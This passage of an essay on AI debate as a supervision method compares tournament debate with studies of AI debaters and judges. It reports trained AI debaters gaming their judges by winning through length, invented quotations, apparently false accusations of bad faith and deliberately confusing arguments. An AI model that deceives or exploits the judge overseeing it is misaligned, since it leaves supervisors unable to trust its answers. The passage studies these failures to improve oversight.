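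A model has no reluctance to exploit the rules unless its training produced it, and it can go through far more debates than a student can. Training might therefore quickly turn up a weakness in the rules that students took years to find or were too embarrassed to use, in which case the human record understates the problem.

The critic that learned to win with length, and later with invented quotations, shows that training can have this effect. Kenton and colleagues also report that the incentives of debate overrode prompts meant to misalign the models, so the pressure to win can be stronger than an instruction. In that case it favoured good behaviour, since pressure to win is dangerous only where a bad argument wins more easily than a good one. Overall, their debate training led to less exploitation of the judge than training in which a weaker model graded each answer.

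In a comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, David Africa says that AI debaters tend to be too eager to agree and have trouble arguing aggressively. He is wary of training them to be more aggressive, because the aggression might spread to their other behaviour. Most experiments on AI debate have used models that researchers only prompted to argue, so their debaters may be less manipulative than models trained to win would be.

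### Whether the judges have the same weaknesses

The experiment with detective stories is the most direct test of whether debaters' tricks work on the judges of AI debates. The side that spoke first won 67% of the votes when it used a device such as jargon or length, and 50% when its opponent did. Together, these devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points, which is half of that gap.

Liu and colleagues also asked people, after they had voted, whether they had noticed anything biased about the debate. Only 30% correctly identified the side using a device. Those who did voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This suggests judges could learn to resist such devices, but people who were already unconvinced by a speech may also have found it easier to see what was wrong with it.

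The order of speeches also seemed to matter. People named the true culprit 63% of the time when his accuser spoke first and 41% when his accuser spoke second. Debaters in leagues worry more about the advantage of speaking last. However, there were only four stories, each with a fixed order, so the true culprit may simply have looked guiltier in the two where his accuser spoke first.

This experiment moderately supports the argument from precedent, because it shows that people reading an AI debate can be swayed by the kinds of devices that sway tournament judges. But the researchers told the models which devices to use, so we don't know whether training would have led to the same ones. People also saw only debates that had already swayed an AI judge, so we can't tell whether the devices that fool models are especially good at fooling people.

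Some weaknesses clearly don't carry over when the judge reads a transcript, because she can't mishear it and can reread any line. Speaking fast then gives debaters no advantage, although writing a lot might. If designers respond by limiting length, debaters gain from compressing their arguments. Models under such a limit might even start to debate in a more efficient, "inhuman language", a possibility raised in the forum post. Piotrowski's arrow from "data centers" to "extinction" is a milder, human example of such compression.

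In training, the judge is usually another model, because people are too slow and expensive to judge every debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that human and AI judges can respond quite differently to the same debates. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and "mirror life". Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued, one for each statement, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

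The study assigned 507 people to five arrangements. About half started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, so the study is a good test of belief bias. For comparison, some people questioned a single model that argued for one of the statements, an arrangement researchers call consultancy.

| Judge | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
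|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| People, after a consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 (not significant) |
| Groups of people voting after a debate, weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3 | 78.9 (not significant) |
| Gemma-3-4B, after a debate | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Debate helped people correct themselves, but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. The group that read debates also happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

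The models in the table started much higher, partly because nobody had given them false beliefs. For a closer comparison with people, the researchers also prompted models with a belief about each topic, and half of these beliefs were false. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while three other models hardly changed. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong, as some weaker models did correct themselves. It is also unclear how much a belief from a prompt resembles a real one, because a model that keeps it may just be following instructions.

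Discussion also affects human and AI judges differently. People gained nothing from discussing a debate after reading it. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. When the panels mixed different models, minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Like-minded judges are also a problem when debate teams can choose their judges through preference ranking, and mixing the panel might help in both settings.

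The debaters in this study were not trained to win over these judges, so the results provide little evidence about what trained debaters would exploit. But they do show that judges differ, so a league's experience is a better guide to a human judge than to Gemma-3-4B, and a rule that works with one AI judge needs to be tested again with another.

### When one exposed flaw is enough

Even if models exploit judges much as students do, they may debate under different incentives. Debate leagues assign the sides. A team with the weaker case can win only if its opponents argue badly or the judge makes a mistake, so it has a strong incentive to cause one. Irving and colleagues let each debater choose its own answer, and both may choose the same one. A debater that knows the right answer can give it, so neither is assigned a wrong answer that it must mislead the judge to defend.

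This removes much of the incentive to exploit the judge, but researchers often don't use it. They assign one side a wrong answer to test whether the judge can spot it. In the mathematics experiment, a critic facing a correct solution could gain only by misleading the judge, like a student debater assigned the wrong side.

Irving and colleagues also let a debater win by exposing a flaw in only one of its opponent's arguments, even if the opponent made many. They contrast this with competitive debate, where debaters suffer for every argument they leave unanswered.

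In the earlier illustration of a policy round, the negative got its chance to win by making 26 arguments, 11 more than the affirmative could answer. If one exposed flaw were enough to lose the round, extra arguments would hurt the negative, because the affirmative could ignore 25 of them and spend all five minutes on the worst one. Suppose each argument has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that the affirmative can expose, independently of the others. The negative would then avoid an exposed flaw 95% of the time with one argument, 77% of the time with five, and only 26% of the time with 26.

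The negative also couldn't drop the arguments that went badly and concentrate on another. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday, in which Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice says that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, she loses, because she has admitted that she couldn't defend Alaska against Bali.

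These rules are meant to settle a large question by looking at a small part of it. Suppose Alice miscounts the prime numbers up to a million. To defend her total, she has to give a count for each half of the range, and at least one of those must be wrong too. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice divides it again, and after about 20 steps they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check without having counted anything.

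Many real arguments don't divide so neatly. The case for national health insurance might rest on ten pieces of weak evidence that are convincing together, and a flaw in one of them shouldn't defeat the whole case. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They admit that people find such arguments hard to judge. They also worry that a judge who has heard one moving argument and one that turned out to be misleading may keep believing the moving one.

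Debate leagues have sometimes let one fault decide a round. This works fairly well for altered quotations, which a judge can check, but theory arguments led debaters to look for trivial violations. An AI debater that needs only one flaw to win would have the same reason to object to a rounding error that doesn't affect the conclusion. The judge would then have to decide whether the flaw matters, which requires some of the judgement the rule was meant to avoid.

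### Arguments too confusing to refute

In the second half of 2019, researchers at OpenAI tried to make a version of this work with people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates over short but tricky physics questions, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to get more than 90% of the questions right after reading for at most ten minutes.

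Early debates, in which people wrote freely, didn't work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater would ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or ask another one instead, and judges lost track of which objections he had answered. A flow would have helped them keep track, but he could also control how everyone approached the problem. He would divide it up in a misleading way and then make claims that were each true, leaving the honest debater to attack his framework instead of presenting her own.

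The researchers therefore made the debaters narrow their dispute. Each gave a short argument, the other objected to parts of it, and the next round dealt with only one of the objections. A debater could also accept an objection and add it to their argument, so they didn't have to lose the debate over a trivial mistake.

Dishonest debaters responded by being vague. An argument could be at most 250 characters long, and few ideas in physics can be stated precisely at that length. One debater claimed that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part of his argument under attack. The honest debater could see this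 but often couldn't explain it in the space she had. Judges couldn't just punish vagueness, because the limit sometimes made her vague too.

In a policy round, a witness who knows where the questions are leading can choose a convenient meaning on the spot. To prevent this, Barnes and colleagues wanted debaters to cross-examine a copy of their opponent as he was when he made the claim, before he knew which part they would attack. If the copy says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step about spilling. If different copies give different answers, she shows the judge the contradiction. No league could use this procedure, which with people requires backtracking or a partner who waits outside the room, but researchers can copy a model whenever they like. Barnes and colleagues found it promising in several examples, but they had not yet tested it thoroughly.

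Relying on debaters to expose flaws doesn't help when neither of them knows where the mistake is. Beth Barnes ran into this problem when she played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. Under the rules, the judge accepted an argument if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. As the honest debater, she was confident that the pipes would squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, to argue that one would squirt further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the faulty step.

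A dishonest debater could deliberately make an argument so long or confusing that nobody can locate the error. Suppose one of its 1,024 steps is wrong, and the honest debater has to say which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. If she can only guess, she has to guess correctly ten times in a row. Her chance of finding the error is then one in 1,024, and more speaking time wouldn't improve it.

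This closely resembles the concession rule, except that the other side lacks an answer rather than the time to give one. Requiring only one flaw removes the reward for making many arguments, but it still rewards making one that is impossible to inspect. The trials were small, and the write-up gives no count of how often such arguments succeeded. But the problem can arise even with a careful judge, so better judges alone wouldn't solve it.

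### University debaters under new rules

In a later experiment, people from competitive debate argued under different rules. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge hadn't read the story.

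Each turn could be up to 750 characters long, of which up to 250 could be quotations. The software checked every quotation against the story and highlighted it, so the judge knew that the words were genuine. Debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time and then took turns. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but each further round lowered her score:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

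Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the right answer, and *t* is the number of times she continued the debate. A judge who stopped at once and said 50% scored −1. Moving from 80% to 90% on the right answer gained 0.17 points, enough to offset the deduction for three more rounds. A debater's score depended on the probability the judge gave to his answer. It had no deduction for length, because the researchers didn't want debaters who expected to lose to give up early.

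The table compares these rules with the others.

| | Policy debate | Irving and colleagues | Barnes and colleagues | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the sides | The tournament | The debaters | The researchers | The researchers |
| Limit on each turn | Minutes | Short statements | 250 characters for an argument | 750 characters |
| When the debate ends | After eight speeches | At a set limit | When no disputed objection remains, or at a set limit | When the judge stops it |
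| An argument nobody refutes | Many judges treat it as conceded | The opponent can ignore it and attack another | The judge accepts it | The judge decides what it is worth |

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, in which one person argued alone for an answer that was wrong half the time. The difference was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with four. People who argued alone for a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, so these debaters were able to mislead when nobody could contradict them.

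This gives some reason to hope that rules can change what debaters do. Members of a university debate team, arguing to win, helped judges find the truth more often than not. But the debates differed from a tournament in more than their rules. The questions had known answers, judges learned after each debate whether they had been right, and nobody had spent years looking for weaknesses in the format.

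Judges were wrong in about two dozen debates, and these mistakes show where such weaknesses might be. The researchers recorded one or more reasons for each mistake. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument. Rhetoric and style swayed the judge in only 8%, or about two debates. That is less than Liu and colleagues' results would suggest, perhaps because the judges could ask questions and see genuine quotations, and so had less need to rely on style.

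In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge stopped after a single round, before either side had replied to the other. In another 8%, the judge stopped immediately after changing her mind. The penalty for extra rounds gave judges a reason to stop early in both cases. It protected them from debaters who might prolong the debate, but it also favored debaters who made a good first impression. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for one more round in these situations.

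They also didn't adopt the idea that one exposed lie should lose the debate. Honest debaters sometimes misread the story, and in at least one debate the honest side lied on purpose because it seemed the best way to win. In another, the dishonest debater persuaded the judge that the honest one had lied. Judges nevertheless came to vote strongly against anyone caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to. This resembles how conventions develop among league judges, and this convention was useful.

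Long, confusing arguments were not a significant problem. This is consistent with what Barnes and colleagues saw, because a quotation can often settle a question about a story but rarely one about physics. Michael and colleagues mention that, on harder subjects, a cautious judge could vote for a side only if it has positively proved its case. Such a judge would no longer reward an argument just because nobody could refute it, but would also have to leave more questions undecided, including some that debate is supposed to answer.

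When the experiment was run with GPT-4 as a debater, debate had no advantage over consultancy. This result is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 repeated its quotations and was poor at defending wrong answers. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said his group had trained a model to debate and found that judges became more accurate as it got better at winning. He also said that Google DeepMind researchers had found no benefit from debate on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

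An audience member asked whether rewarding good debaters would also make them manipulative. Michael answered that designers have to rely on the opponent to point out manipulation, and on norms such as ignoring debaters who aren't arguing in good faith. Human debaters tried something similar with theory arguments, which also became a way to win. A model that can gain votes by accusing its opponent of bad faith may learn to make the accusation whether or not it is true, as the proposer in the mathematics experiment apparently did.

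### Tested rules or a list of failures

Former debaters disagree about how much AI researchers should learn from competitive debate. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, written by someone who spent three years in high school policy debate, argues that the format's rules are worth borrowing because people have refined them over decades of play against opponents who were trying to get around them. AI researchers are now meeting some of the same tricks. For example, some critics save their best point for the end, and policy debate already has a rule against new arguments in rebuttals.

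The author also suggests cross-examination, which could expose errors and bad citations. Separate models could specialise in different speeches, as students do. Researchers could also run the same debate twice, with the models switching sides, to see whether the result depends on the answer or on the debater. The author calls the plans and kritiks in policy rounds ridiculous, but still says the game is a useful reference because AI debate also has a problem with players gaming the rules.

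David Africa and Ethan Elasky think there is more to learn from human formats about how debate fails. Africa, who complained about buzzwords in parliamentary debate, says he has seen similar things in a few of his own AI experiments. He worries that extra roles and rules would complicate self-play, and he expects AI debates to look very different from human ones after enough training.

Elasky's main objection is that human debate and AI debate have different purposes. A human team has to present its whole case in its constructive speeches, whereas AI debate theory deals with arguments far too large to present in full, and the debaters explore only the branch they disagree about. He says that many people with experience of human debate, himself included, are slow to appreciate this. And if the most competitive formats have degenerated as far as he thinks, it is hard to see their rules as well-tested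 protections.

The author accepted much of this, and had not known about Barnes and colleagues' work when writing the post. But the author replied that when a rule fails in law or other human institutions, people often refine it instead of returning to a simpler one. That is reasonable, but CEDA and Public Forum were already attempts to refine earlier formats, and debaters brought fast speaking into both.

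Africa and Elasky make the stronger case about which lessons carry over. A failure can recur as soon as a model finds the same weakness in the judge, and training is good at finding weaknesses. Protections carry over only if whatever made them work is also present. A student who invents a quotation risks disqualification and the contempt of everyone she knows in debate. A model loses only some reward, so if the judge catches one invention in ten, inventing quotations may still increase the model's average reward.

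The difference can also favour AI debate. Leagues couldn't stop judges from enjoying fast speeches or voting on trivial theory arguments. Someone who trains a model can choose the judge, enforce a word limit exactly and check every quotation automatically. A rule that failed because judges ignored it may therefore be worth trying again, but probably not one that debaters learned to follow while still exploiting the judge.

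Experiments could settle some of this disagreement, and the post proposes measuring the borrowed rules against a simpler protocol. Researchers could train one pair of models with a ban on new arguments in the last turn and another pair without it, on questions with known answers. They would count how often the judge chose wrongly and check whether the models had learned to use placeholders like "emergency rooms aren't enough".
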